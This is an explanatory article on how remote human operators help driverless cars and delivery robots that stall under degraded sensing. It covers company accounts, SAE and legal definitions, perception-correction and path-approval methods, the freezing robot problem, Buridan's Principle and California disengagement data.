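# When human advice helps an autonomous system that cannot see clearly

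## How a stopped machine asks a person for help

Driverless cars, delivery robots and other autonomous systems sometimes stop because they cannot choose what to do next. This is called a stall, as is repeating a manoeuvre without making progress. One cause is degraded sensing, which is poor sensor input due to rain, dust, darkness or a dirty lens. The companies that run these machines employ operators, who usually work far from the road and can answer a question, correct what the machine has detected, permit a manoeuvre, suggest a path or, in some systems, take over the controls. Whether this helps depends on what the machine was missing and whether a person can supply it using the same sensors.

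A driverless taxi might encounter a low grey shape in its lane during heavy rain. Drops on the camera covers blur the picture, so the software cannot tell whether the shape is a wet plastic bag or a lump of concrete. Oncoming traffic fills the other lane, so the car stops. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines many of the terms used in automated driving, describes nearly the same situation without the rain. A car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over, and a person looking through its cameras recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

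### From a wet lens to a question

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a self-driving car into three stages: sense, plan and act. For sensing, the test cars that Zoox (2025) describes carry cameras to identify road users and objects, lidar (a laser scanner) to build a live three-dimensional picture, and radar to measure the distance and speed of objects. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects and works out where the car is. Other software predicts where each object will go. The planning stage uses the list to choose a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed along that path. Control software converts the result into steering, throttle and braking.

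In the rain scene, the problem starts in perception. The planner works from the list of detected objects, and when the list includes a solid object in the lane and there is no room to pass, the planner can only wait.

The software usually gives each entry on the list a confidence score, which it computes from the sensor data. A score of 0.6 for "solid obstacle" roughly reflects how much the input resembles the examples of solid obstacles from which the software learned. It doesn't settle whether the object on the road is a bag or concrete, but scores can still be informative on average. If about nine hundred of a thousand detections with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right, the scores are well calibrated and the planner can treat them as probabilities. Calibration measured on dry streets may not hold in a downpour, because the images no longer look like the ones in the test.

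A detector can also be confident and wrong, and help requests reveal mainly the errors that make a machine too cautious. Shi and colleagues mention a shadow or road marking that the software misreads as an obstacle. The car stops for it, so an operator may learn of the mistake. If the software instead misread a concrete block as spray, the car would drive on without asking for help.

### The request and the answer

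*Fleet response*, a public account from the robotaxi company Waymo (2024), compares the company's help requests to phoning a friend. In early 2026, seven developers gave more detail in their replies to questions from the American senator Edward Markey. They included Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

By Waymo's account, the software in the rain scene would send a question about whether the car can safely drive over the object ahead. An available operator would receive live views from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. The operator could also rewind the video, which might settle the question, since a gust may have lifted the object a few seconds earlier. The operator would typically answer within seconds of the request.

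Meanwhile, the car keeps processing its own sensor data. If the rain eases or the shape blows away, the car moves off without waiting for a reply. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an operator replies.

When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the car's current surroundings and can delay or reject it. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi developer, send a proposed plan with the request. The operator approves the plan or suggests a different one, but the software won't execute either plan if it detects something in the path.

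That check works well for the cyclist, whom the car detects clearly and the operator may have missed. It works less well for the bag, because the car's own perception is in doubt and an instruction to drive on requires the software to disregard an object it has detected. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make the car less able to avoid a collision, and they would require the operator to keep watching while the car follows such advice.

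Sometimes no answer comes, or the answer does not help. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Motional can send staff to the car.

Motional reports that requests like the one in the rain scene, which concern unusual static obstacles, have fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and steering around things. Other requests arise when the car sees clearly but is unsure what the scene requires. Waymo's standard example is a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the car may detect every cone correctly and still need to know which lane they close. The request in the rain scene came instead from perceptual uncertainty, which is doubt about what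 is there.

All of this comes from companies' descriptions of their own designs. Senator Markey's office called the operators' role "important and little-understood", and the companies' replies leave part of it unexplained. Waymo and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, treated as confidential the share of sessions in which human input changes a vehicle's plan, and Aurora gave no figure. But in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against an industry best practice from AVSC (2023), a consortium of automated-vehicle developers. Among other things, it examined whether the operators were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them. The audit is decent evidence that the process exists as Waymo describes it, but Waymo's letter contains no figures on how often the operators' answers are right.

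### What kind of stop it is

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. A driverless taxi must be able to reach this condition without human help after a failure that affects its driving or when it leaves its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places, times of day, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for.

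Heavy rain is hard to fit into this scheme. Weather can change within minutes, and under J3016 a passing change does not necessarily take the car out of its domain. The driving system itself has to determine when conditions are too bad to continue, using sensors that the rain has degraded.

Not every stall is a minimal risk condition. The taxi in the scene has braked for an object, as a human driver might, and will drive on if it gets a quick answer. Otherwise, it may abandon the trip and look for somewhere to park. The order of events also varies. AVSC describes a vehicle that meets circumstances beyond its design, enters a minimal risk condition and can then request help. Waymo's cars may send a question while still approaching a construction site, sometimes when the software could confidently proceed without an answer and a second opinion only adds some safety.

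A vehicle in a minimal risk condition may still pose more risk than people would accept, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They found that this response can be unsafe under their assumptions. A taxi stopped in a live lane in poor visibility is exposed in a similar way, so getting it moving matters for safety as well as for business.

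### Assistance, driving and monitoring

J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a distant person to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue when the driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The system still does all the driving. In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of the driving in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating, and has authority to overrule the system. These definitions now carry legal weight. The California DMV explains in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules on autonomous vehicles that it aligned its terms with J3016 after companies objected to an earlier draft.

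In remote monitoring, an operator watches the vehicle in real time and has only indirect influence on it (Hans and Walter, 2025, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*). Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of operation because, they argue, a person can watch effectively only with some purpose, such as being ready to assist or drive.

Most of the companies that wrote to Markey say their operators assist the car rather than control it, a position summed up by the title of Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla is the exception. As a last resort, its operators may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

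Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing assistance from driving by the stage at which the vehicle's software takes in the operator's input. Input that enters at the sense or plan stage is assistance, while input that goes directly to the controllers or actuators, at the act stage, is driving. They argue that it is irrelevant whether the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals or a mouse.

In the rain scene, "that is a bag" is input to the sense stage and "pass it on the left" is input to the plan stage, so both are assistance. An operator who presses a pedal is driving if the press itself moves the car, but assisting if the software treats the press only as evidence that a human would drive over the shape and then determines how to proceed.

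The proposal makes clear who is driving at a given moment, which a list of office equipment cannot do. Its drawback is that outsiders can rarely observe where an input enters the software. For example, Waymo has a tool, used only in training, that could let an operator prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. This sounds much like driving, but whether it counts as driving under the proposal would depend on details of the software.

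Hans and Walter also say that assistance can begin only once the car has stopped, whereas a remote driver can take over while it is moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and Waymo's example of a car that sends its question on the way to a construction site suggests that they overstate the difference. The difference does hold in the rain scene, where the car has already stopped by the time anyone looks.

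### Help that nobody requested

In the exchanges described so far, the machine asks for help, but an operator can also step in unasked. Shi and colleagues call assistance reactive when the machine requests it and proactive when the operator initiates it, for example by noticing a defect and deactivating the vehicle. The terminology is unsettled. The British standards body, BSI (2023), excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance, so under its definition halting a car to prevent a collision does not count as remote assistance, even if the car's own software carries out the stop.

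Unlike requested help, unrequested help needs somebody to be watching. At most of these companies, nobody is assigned to watch one car throughout its trip. Waymo's operators do not continuously monitor vehicles, and they return to a common pool after each request. Tesla's operators connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. Zoox monitors its fleet, but its operators enter the decision only after a request from the car. If the taxi had misread the concrete as spray and kept rolling, an operator with a live view might have stopped it, but no operator would have been watching under a system that relies on requests.

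An instruction helps the taxi that did stop only if it can resolve the stall and leaves things better than no instruction would. If the operator can make out the handles of a carrier bag, an instruction can resolve the stall. It can't if water is blocking the cameras' view, because the operator sees the same grey blur as the software. Even a correct instruction is useless if the rain has already eased and the taxi has moved off, and a wrong one can send the taxi into a lump of concrete it had rightly stopped for.

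## Why a system with uncertain sensing stops

A driverless taxi may stop because it cannot identify an object, such as a grey shape in the rain. It may also stop because its perception software reports, with high confidence, an object that is not there, or because its planner rates every path as too risky. A traffic rule may forbid the only way forward, or hardware or software may fail. These stops look the same to a driver waiting behind, but an operator's answer can end only some of them.

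### Doubt, false detections, rules and faults

When the software cannot tell what an object is, stopping makes sense even if the object is probably harmless. If hitting a lump of concrete is a thousand times as bad as stopping, a 1% chance of concrete makes driving on ten times as bad, on average, as stopping.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) adds similar caution to a simulated cruise control whose vision software made larger errors in rain and fog. The correction estimates which road situations could have produced the current reading and acts on the riskiest of them. It kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and those trips took only 2.8% longer on average. A cruise control can usually handle the worst interpretation by slowing down a little, but the taxi can't, because it has nowhere to go if the grey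 shape is concrete. It can move again if outside information rules that out.

A false detection is a different problem, because the software registers no uncertainty. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, give puddles and tricks of the light as examples of things that can stop a car. Waiting may not help, since the detector will probably give the same result for the same puddle. A person can often help by deleting the object from the car's list. But if the software treats the obstacle as certain, it may request a way round it without mentioning the puddle, when the useful answer is that there is no obstacle.

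Sometimes the car detects everything correctly and has room to move, but a rule stops it. For example, a van may be double-parked beside a solid centre line that the planner will not let the car cross. An operator can let the car proceed by granting an exception, if the system's designers allow that and the operator can see that the other lane is clear.

Parked vehicles caused similar trouble in the road tests reported in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drove a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software over 236 km of mixed traffic, with a safety driver on board and a remote operator standing by. The remote operator stepped in five times to end an "operational deadlock", which the researchers define as a state in which the vehicle has stopped safely but cannot plan a valid path onwards. That definition covers both a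 forbidden path and a lack of room, so the five cases do not show how often permission alone would have been enough.

The same test produced a clear example of a fault. While the van waited at a traffic light, the interface between the driving software and the vehicle disconnected. Restoring it required a complete restart, which the team could not do in traffic, so someone had to take over by hand. Advice would not have helped, because the software receiving it could no longer move the van. The interface also failed twice while the van was steering, and both times the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

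### The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a crowded canteen may identify every person correctly and still find no acceptable path. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) examines it at length. A typical planner predicts where each person will walk, draws a region around the prediction to allow for error, and rejects any path that enters a region. In a dense crowd, these regions can cover the whole floor, so the planner rejects every path.

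They grow because errors accumulate. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving things, describes its uncertainty about a person's position and speed with a matrix Σ. When no new measurements arrive, it updates the matrix at each time step:

Σₜ₊₁ = A Σₜ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

A represents the assumed motion, such as walking at a constant velocity, and the last term adds uncertainty for random changes in that motion. Suppose the filter's estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. After four seconds, that alone gives a standard deviation of 1.2 metres in position. A planner that keeps clear of two standard deviations on either side would close off a strip 4.8 metres wide for a single pedestrian.

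Earlier researchers tried to reduce the growing uncertainty with better models of individual walkers, or to cap it on the grounds that the robot would soon measure again and replan. Trautman argues that neither remedy is enough, because the basic mistake is to predict the crowd as if people would not react to the robot. When three people walk shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, the gaps between them are too narrow even if the planner has their exact paths. A planner that treats those paths as fixed has to stop or swing far out of the way, and in one of Trautman's runs the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. People in the same position get through because everyone shifts a little.

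Trautman's alternative predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, favouring combinations in which they make room for each other. The tests comprised 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simple reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

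This is good evidence about planning but little evidence about degraded sensing, because overhead cameras tracked the diners. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a later planner, notes that work relying on fixed cameras or simulation does not fully account for practical problems such as losing sensor data when the robot moves.

Several newer planners account for people's cooperation. Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, combine prediction and planning in one calculation, so the plan allows for people stepping aside. They report nearly 7 km of autonomous travel over two hours, indoors and outdoors. Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Easy Way Through*, add a general assumption of cooperation to a model of collision risk and direct the robot towards gaps in the crowd, which typically makes its path slightly longer.

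A planner that treats regions of uncertainty as strict limits may find no solution. The planner in *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first treats the limits as soft, which keeps the problem solvable, and then checks the resulting path and a fallback manoeuvre against calibrated error bounds before the robot moves. A path can still fail that check, so the robot is less likely to freeze but still can.

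Some designers accept the risk of freezing in return for a stronger guarantee. Worst-case planning assumes only that people's movements stay within certain bounds, so it doesn't need to predict them accurately. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists worst-case planning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

Poor sensing presumably makes freezing more likely, since wider regions of uncertainty can block the way through even a thinner crowd. But if the planner would freeze even with perfect predictions, an operator who points out where everybody is will not get it moving. The operator has to give it other help, for example by telling it that people are making room and it can edge forward, or by choosing a route around the crowd. Telling it that people are making room is a forecast of their behaviour, and may be out of date within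 seconds.

### Buridan's Principle

A taxi that could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right seems to face another difficulty, since nothing favours either side. In the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, an animal starves halfway between two bales of hay for this reason. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport applied the puzzle to physical systems in *Buridan's Principle* (1984). He argued that no mechanism can guarantee a choice between separate options by a fixed deadline if the choice depends on something that varies continuously.

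The argument has four premises:

1. The input is continuous. The ass can start at any point x between one bale at 0 and the other at 1.
2. The outcomes are separate. An ass that starts at 0 stays there, and so does an ass that starts at 1.
3. The mechanism is continuous. If Aₜ(x) is the position at time t of an ass that started at x, a small enough change in x makes only a small change in Aₜ(x).
4. There is a deadline, so t is fixed.

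Since Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1, a continuous Aₜ must take every value in between, so some starting points leave the ass between the bales when time runs out. These points form a range, because moving the start very slightly still leaves the ass short of both bales. A later deadline may shrink the range but cannot remove it.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Lamport defends it as a long-standing assumption of physics, but concedes that no experiment of finite precision could confirm it. For quantum measurement, where outcomes appear to jump, he analyses one device in detail but offers no general proof.

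Lamport accepts that noise prevents anyone from trapping the ass on purpose, just as tiny vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. But the ass can still be trapped by accident, because a vibration is as likely to keep a randomly placed ball on the edge as to knock it off. The vibrations become part of the starting conditions, and the outcome still depends continuously on those conditions.

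A timer does not solve the problem either. Suppose the rule is to go left if the car has not chosen within five seconds. The car may be just beginning to move right when the timer runs out, and the system must then decide whether that counts as having chosen. This is another discrete decision about a continuous quantity. Always going left would avoid the decision, but the car would then go left even when the left was blocked. Adding an exception for a blocked left side would again require a discrete decision, this time about whether the left is blocked.

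Engineers can make the failure extremely rare. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every nanosecond, for example, it would fall to about one in a billion after thirty nanoseconds.

Those timescales suggest that a true Buridan tie is a poor explanation for a taxi that has waited ten minutes behind a van. Once the software has stored numerical scores for two routes, it can compare them on schedule and, if they are equal, take the first route on its list. Lamport locates the difficulty where the computer takes in input from outside, as when it converts a video signal into numbers or receives a message at an arbitrary moment. A slower version of the problem seems more likely in traffic. As the rain varies, a confidence score may drift back and forth across a threshold, so that the car repeatedly starts and brakes. Lamport describes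 a hesitant driver at a railway crossing who switches between the brake and the accelerator in much the same way.

An instruction from outside makes a tie unlikely to last. "Pass on the left" adds a large weight to one side, and only an improbable balance among the other inputs could cancel it. But the computer first has to register that the instruction has arrived. In Lamport's example, an external device signals the computer by raising a voltage from 0 to 5 volts, and the computer checks the voltage at every step. If it checks in the middle of the change, it may find 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits could read as a 0 and others as a 1. The computer therefore has to make a discrete decision about whether a message has arrived, and that decision depends on a continuous input, the time of arrival. Modern computers allow enough time to make a failure here much less likely than other breakdowns,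 so the problem is negligible in practice, but the instruction does not eliminate it. The taxi must then make another decision when it checks the advice against its own sensor data.

### What the disengagement reports show

To learn what goes wrong on real roads, Brecht and colleagues looked at California's disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode ends because the technology fails or safety requires a person to take over. The reports for December 2020 to November 2021 contain 2,629 disengagements. An analysis they cite attributes 708 to object detection, 669 to path planning and 294 to localization (working out where the car is). Trajectory planning accounts for 254, lane detection for 157, actuators (the parts that steer, brake and accelerate) for 137 and software components for 135. Smaller categories make up the rest.

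Brecht and colleagues judged that a remote operator could in principle solve the five largest categories, which make up 79% of the total, but not actuator or software failures. They judged each category as a whole, and the figure does not predict how often an operator would have succeeded.

The mix of causes is different in later reports. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by cause for the US Department of Transportation. Errors in predicting what other road users would do were the most common, at about 24%, followed by planning errors at 21% and perception and system problems at 17% each. The two analyses divide up the causes differently, and prediction is not among the main causes in the older one, so the figures do not show that perception has improved since 2021.

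The disengagement reports also contain little detail. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4% of them. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, some purely out of caution. When *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) grouped the 2023 reports by computer, about 54% fell into one cluster that mixed hardware, maps, perception, prediction and planning. The reports contain even less about remote help. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, in which a remote operator initiated only two.

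Seegert and colleagues could be more specific because they had the van's own logs. Of their 30 disengagements, they traced 12 to perception, eight to planning, three to hardware and one to localization. The safety driver caused the other six, with no fault in the system. The van was a research prototype tested on one suburban route over four days, so the proportions may not hold for a commercial fleet.

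Disengagement counts do not directly measure stalls. They include a test driver grabbing the wheel to avoid a collision, but may omit a car that sits behind a van until the van leaves. The last annual reports cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025, but the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) cautions that they are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also omit driving under deployment permits, which includes Waymo's commercial service.

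The California DMV dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report vehicle immobilizations, among other things. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that an immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless vehicle cannot continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. Each report must give the length of the stop, the attempts to move the vehicle and whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle. These data on stalls are much better, but they have a large gap for studying advice, because a stall does not count as an immobilization if an operator's answer gets the car moving again under its own control.

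### Whether stopping is safe

Lamport's comparison of two drivers shows why stopping is attractive. A driver who hesitates at a railway crossing may end up on the track when the train arrives. But a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake, which removes the deadline for choosing a side. This works because nothing else is using the road, whereas a taxi that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

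Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, use publicly documented incidents to argue that a minimal risk condition can create hazards of its own. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away. The case closest to the taxi in the rain also happened in Austin, where several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in 2024. They partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and limited how far ahead other drivers could see.

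These cases show that a stationary car is not always safe. They don't show how often stopping does harm, because the collection doesn't count harmless stops or estimate what would have happened if the cars had driven on. Some entries don't involve stopping, such as those about cars that drove through emergency scenes. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for worsening the injuries of a pedestrian trapped under a car. The California State Assembly gives a different account of what appears to be the same crash, which involved a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023. In that account, the car stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, so the further injury came from moving again, and staying put would have been better.

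Other evidence suggests that obstructive stops were more than isolated incidents. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described emergency calls about unplanned stops that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most calls came late at night, when few people were around to notice. The Assembly's paper also cites a finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes in California's reports from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That is consistent with unexpected braking, but it does not show that the automated cars caused the crashes or had stopped without good reason.

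The danger of stopping therefore depends heavily on where the car stops. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre counts as minimizing risk only if the vehicle takes account of its surroundings. A taxi with water on its cameras has to choose where to stop using the same poor images that made it stop.

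## The kinds of instruction that can get it moving

An operator's instruction can range from the word "yes" to continuous steering. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) groups most of these instructions by which parts of the driving software the operator supports or replaces. For example, an operator might correct one detected object and leave the car to plan and drive, or hold a steering wheel and take over nearly everything.

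An instruction has to act on the stage of the software that caused the stall, so a more detailed instruction does not always work better than a simple one. If the taxi has stopped because its software classified a plastic bag as a solid object, waypoints through the bag won't get it moving as long as the planner still treats the bag as solid.

The operator's screen looks much the same for most of these methods. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) notes that Cruise, Motional and Zoox all show several video streams beside a simplified drawing of the road and the objects the car has detected. Having both helps the operator diagnose problems, because an object that appears in the drawing but not in the video is probably a false detection.

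### Answering a question

The simplest instruction is an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as Waymo's example of whether the car can safely drive over an object. The operator looks at the video and answers. The car does all the planning and driving, and can reject the answer if it conflicts with what its sensors detect.

Answering the software's question works well when the software has stalled and needs only one missing fact, but poorly when it has made a confident false detection, because its question is then the wrong one. For example, if a car misclassifies a puddle as an obstacle and requests permission to cross the centre line, approval sends it into the oncoming lane unnecessarily.

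A menu of commands gives the operator more choice. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet interface with commands such as "bypass from left", "progress slowly" and "reroute". They assume the car will usually identify why it has stopped, so the software can list the relevant commands first. If the software identifies the wrong cause, the operator must work out the right one and can choose from a second tab that lists every command.

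### Correcting the car's picture of its surroundings

When the software misperceives the scene, the most direct remedy is to correct its perception. Feiler and Diermeyer (2021), in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, developed a way to do this for false detections and for real but harmless things that the software cannot classify, such as packaging, a small branch or a steaming drain cover.

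They expect false detections to persist because of a trade-off in setting the confidence threshold, the score above which the software counts something as an object. Lowering the threshold makes the software overlook fewer real objects but report more that do not exist. An overlooked object can cause a crash, so engineers have good reason to keep the threshold low and accept some needless stops.

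The car in their design keeps two records of its surroundings. The first is the list of detected objects. The second is an occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground into small cells and marks each one as free or occupied. A false obstacle can appear in either record or in both, so deleting it from the list may not clear the path. The correction proceeds in five steps:

1. The stopped car sends the operator its video, both records and its planned path. The operator's screen wraps the video around a three-dimensional model of the car and draws the detected objects, laser reflections and occupied cells over it.
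2. The operator clicks points on the ground to outline an area that the car may drive through.
3. A module between the perception and planning software finds the detections inside the outline and tags them as ignored.
4. The planner works out a new path from the corrected records. The screen shows this path, but the car does not move yet, so the operator can see what the correction would lead to.
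5. The operator confirms, and the car drives. The operator keeps watching the outlined area and withdraws the correction if the area stops being safe.

Majstorović and colleagues describe a slightly broader version, in which the car reclassifies the outlined area as either free space or an obstacle. Marking an area as an obstacle would help when the software makes the opposite error, such as misreading concrete as spray, but only if an operator happened to be looking.

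The operator is responsible only for the outlined area, and the car handles the rest of the road as usual. Suppose the operator in the rain scene outlines the grey shape and the taxi starts to roll. If a child then runs into another part of the lane, the car should brake by itself. If the child runs into the outlined area, the operator must notice and withdraw the correction. Feiler and Diermeyer therefore recommend a speed limit while a correction is active.

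They also leave it to the operator to recognise when the method does not apply. Their examples are an object that the car must not ignore and a blocked view that stops the operator from seeing the area properly. Water covering the cameras would block the view in this way.

They tested the method in a simulator with five cases. In three, a false obstacle appeared in the object list, in the grid or in both. In the fourth, a false obstacle in the grid stood one metre in front of a real object, and in the fifth the detection was correct. The operator got the car moving again after unnecessary stops and recognised when a stop was justified. The fourth case is the most demanding, since an outline drawn a metre too long would hide the real object as well.

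The test shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how well people would use it. Feiler and Diermeyer give no number of operators, times or error rates. Their simulated planner just drove in a straight line and braked for obstacles, so "replanning" meant only that the car no longer braked. According to Brecht and colleagues, Feiler later found that the method put less mental load on operators than direct remote control did. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) extend the method in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*.

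Brecht and colleagues suggest that operators could also correct other parts of the car's picture of its surroundings, including its map and its predictions of how objects will move. Correcting predictions might help a robot that has frozen in a crowd. It is unclear how long a correction should remain valid.

The method also requires the car's software to have a point between perception and planning where a correction can enter. End-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, generally have no such point. In 2024, Brecht and colleagues knew of no method of remote help designed for end-to-end systems.

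### A smoking manhole cover

Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, simulated a stall of exactly this type on a model of their test track in Karlsruhe. A car on a one-lane road detects the smoke from a manhole cover as an obstacle and stops. The simulation then runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
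|---|---|
| 6 s | The car comes to a stop in front of the smoke |
| 31 s | After 25 seconds at a standstill, the system requests an operator |
| 57 s | The operator decides that the car can ignore the obstacle and sends a change to the planner |
| 61 s | The operator approves the path that the planner proposes, and the car sets off |
| 78 s | The car has passed the smoke, and the operator hands control back |

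The change that the operator sends is to a single number. The planner calculates the car's motion several steps ahead, and at each step k it must satisfy this condition:

θₖ − θ_stop ≤ 0

Here θₖ is the distance the car will have covered along its route by step k, and θ_stop is the furthest point it may reach. The smoke puts θ_stop just in front of the manhole. If that is 20 metres along the route, no plan can go further. When the operator moves θ_stop to the far side of the smoke, say to 40 metres, the planner can find a path straight through. The edges of the lane and the limits on how the car can move stay the same.

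Le Large and colleagues class this as collaborative planning, in which the operator adjusts the planner's limits or chooses among its proposals. Here it has the same effect as perception correction, but the smoke remains an obstacle in the car's picture of the scene, and the operator has changed only how far the car may go. One difference is that perception correction cancels particular detections, whereas moving the limit opens up a stretch of road. They leave for later work the question of what should happen if the scene changes after the operator has moved the limit. For now, their operator has to watch the whole manoeuvre and can stop the car at any point.

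The car stands still for 55 seconds, and the operator accounts for only about half of that. For the first 25 seconds the system waits on a fixed timer, because it identifies a stall only by the car's lack of movement. Le Large and colleagues suggest that a better trigger would consider the situation, for example by waiting longer near a traffic light. The operator then needs 26 seconds to understand the scene and make the change, and four more to check the proposed path. These times come from a demonstration, so they show where delay can arise but not how long operators typically take.

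### Permitting an exception and choosing a path

In the same simulation's second stall, a concrete barrier has fallen off a lorry. The car detects it correctly, and there are solid lines on both sides of the lane. Telling the software to ignore the barrier would cause a crash, so the operator instead gives the car permission to break the rule against crossing a solid line. The operator outlines part of the shoulder, the software adds it to the area in which the car may drive, and the planner proposes a way round for the operator to approve.

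The operator in that simulation has to think of the exception, but in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023), the car's software proposes it. When the car cannot continue within its operational design domain, the software temporarily adds places where it would not normally drive, such as bus lanes, parking areas and pavements, and searches for routes through them. It usually offers the operator up to three paths, each labelled with the rule or limit the car would have to break.

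The search gives each stretch of road a cost:

c = w₁d + w₂ / p

Here d is the distance, p is the designers' preference for driving on that kind of surface, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between them. Suppose w₁ is 1, w₂ is 30, and the designers give a parking area a preference of 3 and a pavement 1. Using the parking area then adds 10 to the cost and the pavement adds 30, so the software recommends the pavement only if that route is more than 20 metres shorter.

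A lot depends on the preferences. The prototype ranked driving on a pavement above crossing a solid line, which is hard to defend if anyone is walking there. The published formula also adds preferences together when a stretch needs two exceptions, so it oddly rates the stretch as preferable to the same stretch needing only one.

The operator picks a path and takes responsibility for whether the exception is legal. The car remains responsible for driving and safety, and can reject an invalid choice or stop at any time. Majstorović and Diermeyer deliberately left the limits concerning objects and weather unchanged, so an operator cannot use this system to send a car through an obstacle it has falsely detected or into rain too heavy for it. They tested the system only in simulation, on fairly simple scenes and without a user study.

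German law divides the work similarly. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a minimal risk condition. It must then propose possible manoeuvres to a "technical supervisor" and supply the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. They may also specify one, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger people. European Union rules from 2022 likewise allow a remote assistant to confirm manoeuvres that the driving system suggests, while the vehicle remains responsible for the driving.

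Approving proposals works well for the van parked beside a solid line, where the software can find a path and needs only permission to take it. It helps less when the software cannot find a path, since there is nothing to approve. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a simulator test of a workstation for the German role. The 34 participants, who met the law's professional criteria, worked through typical scenarios and rated the workstation favourably for usability and acceptance.

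### Waypoints, trajectories and remote driving

If the car can't propose a good path, the operator can supply one through waypoint guidance, clicking a series of points on a map or camera image that the software joins into a path. The car then plans its exact movement along the path, accounting for everything it detects, so it may deviate from the points. This works well at roadworks that are missing from the map, where the operator can tell which way the cones are meant to direct traffic.

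Feiler and Diermeyer doubt that this kind of help makes sense if the car stays responsible for safety. Planners usually search all the free space around the car. If the planner has missed a drivable path, they argue, the fault probably lies in perception, and a path from the operator will be blocked by the same false obstacle. This is a good objection in the rain scene, but it does not apply when the software has detected everything correctly and a traffic rule or an over-cautious prediction is stopping the car.

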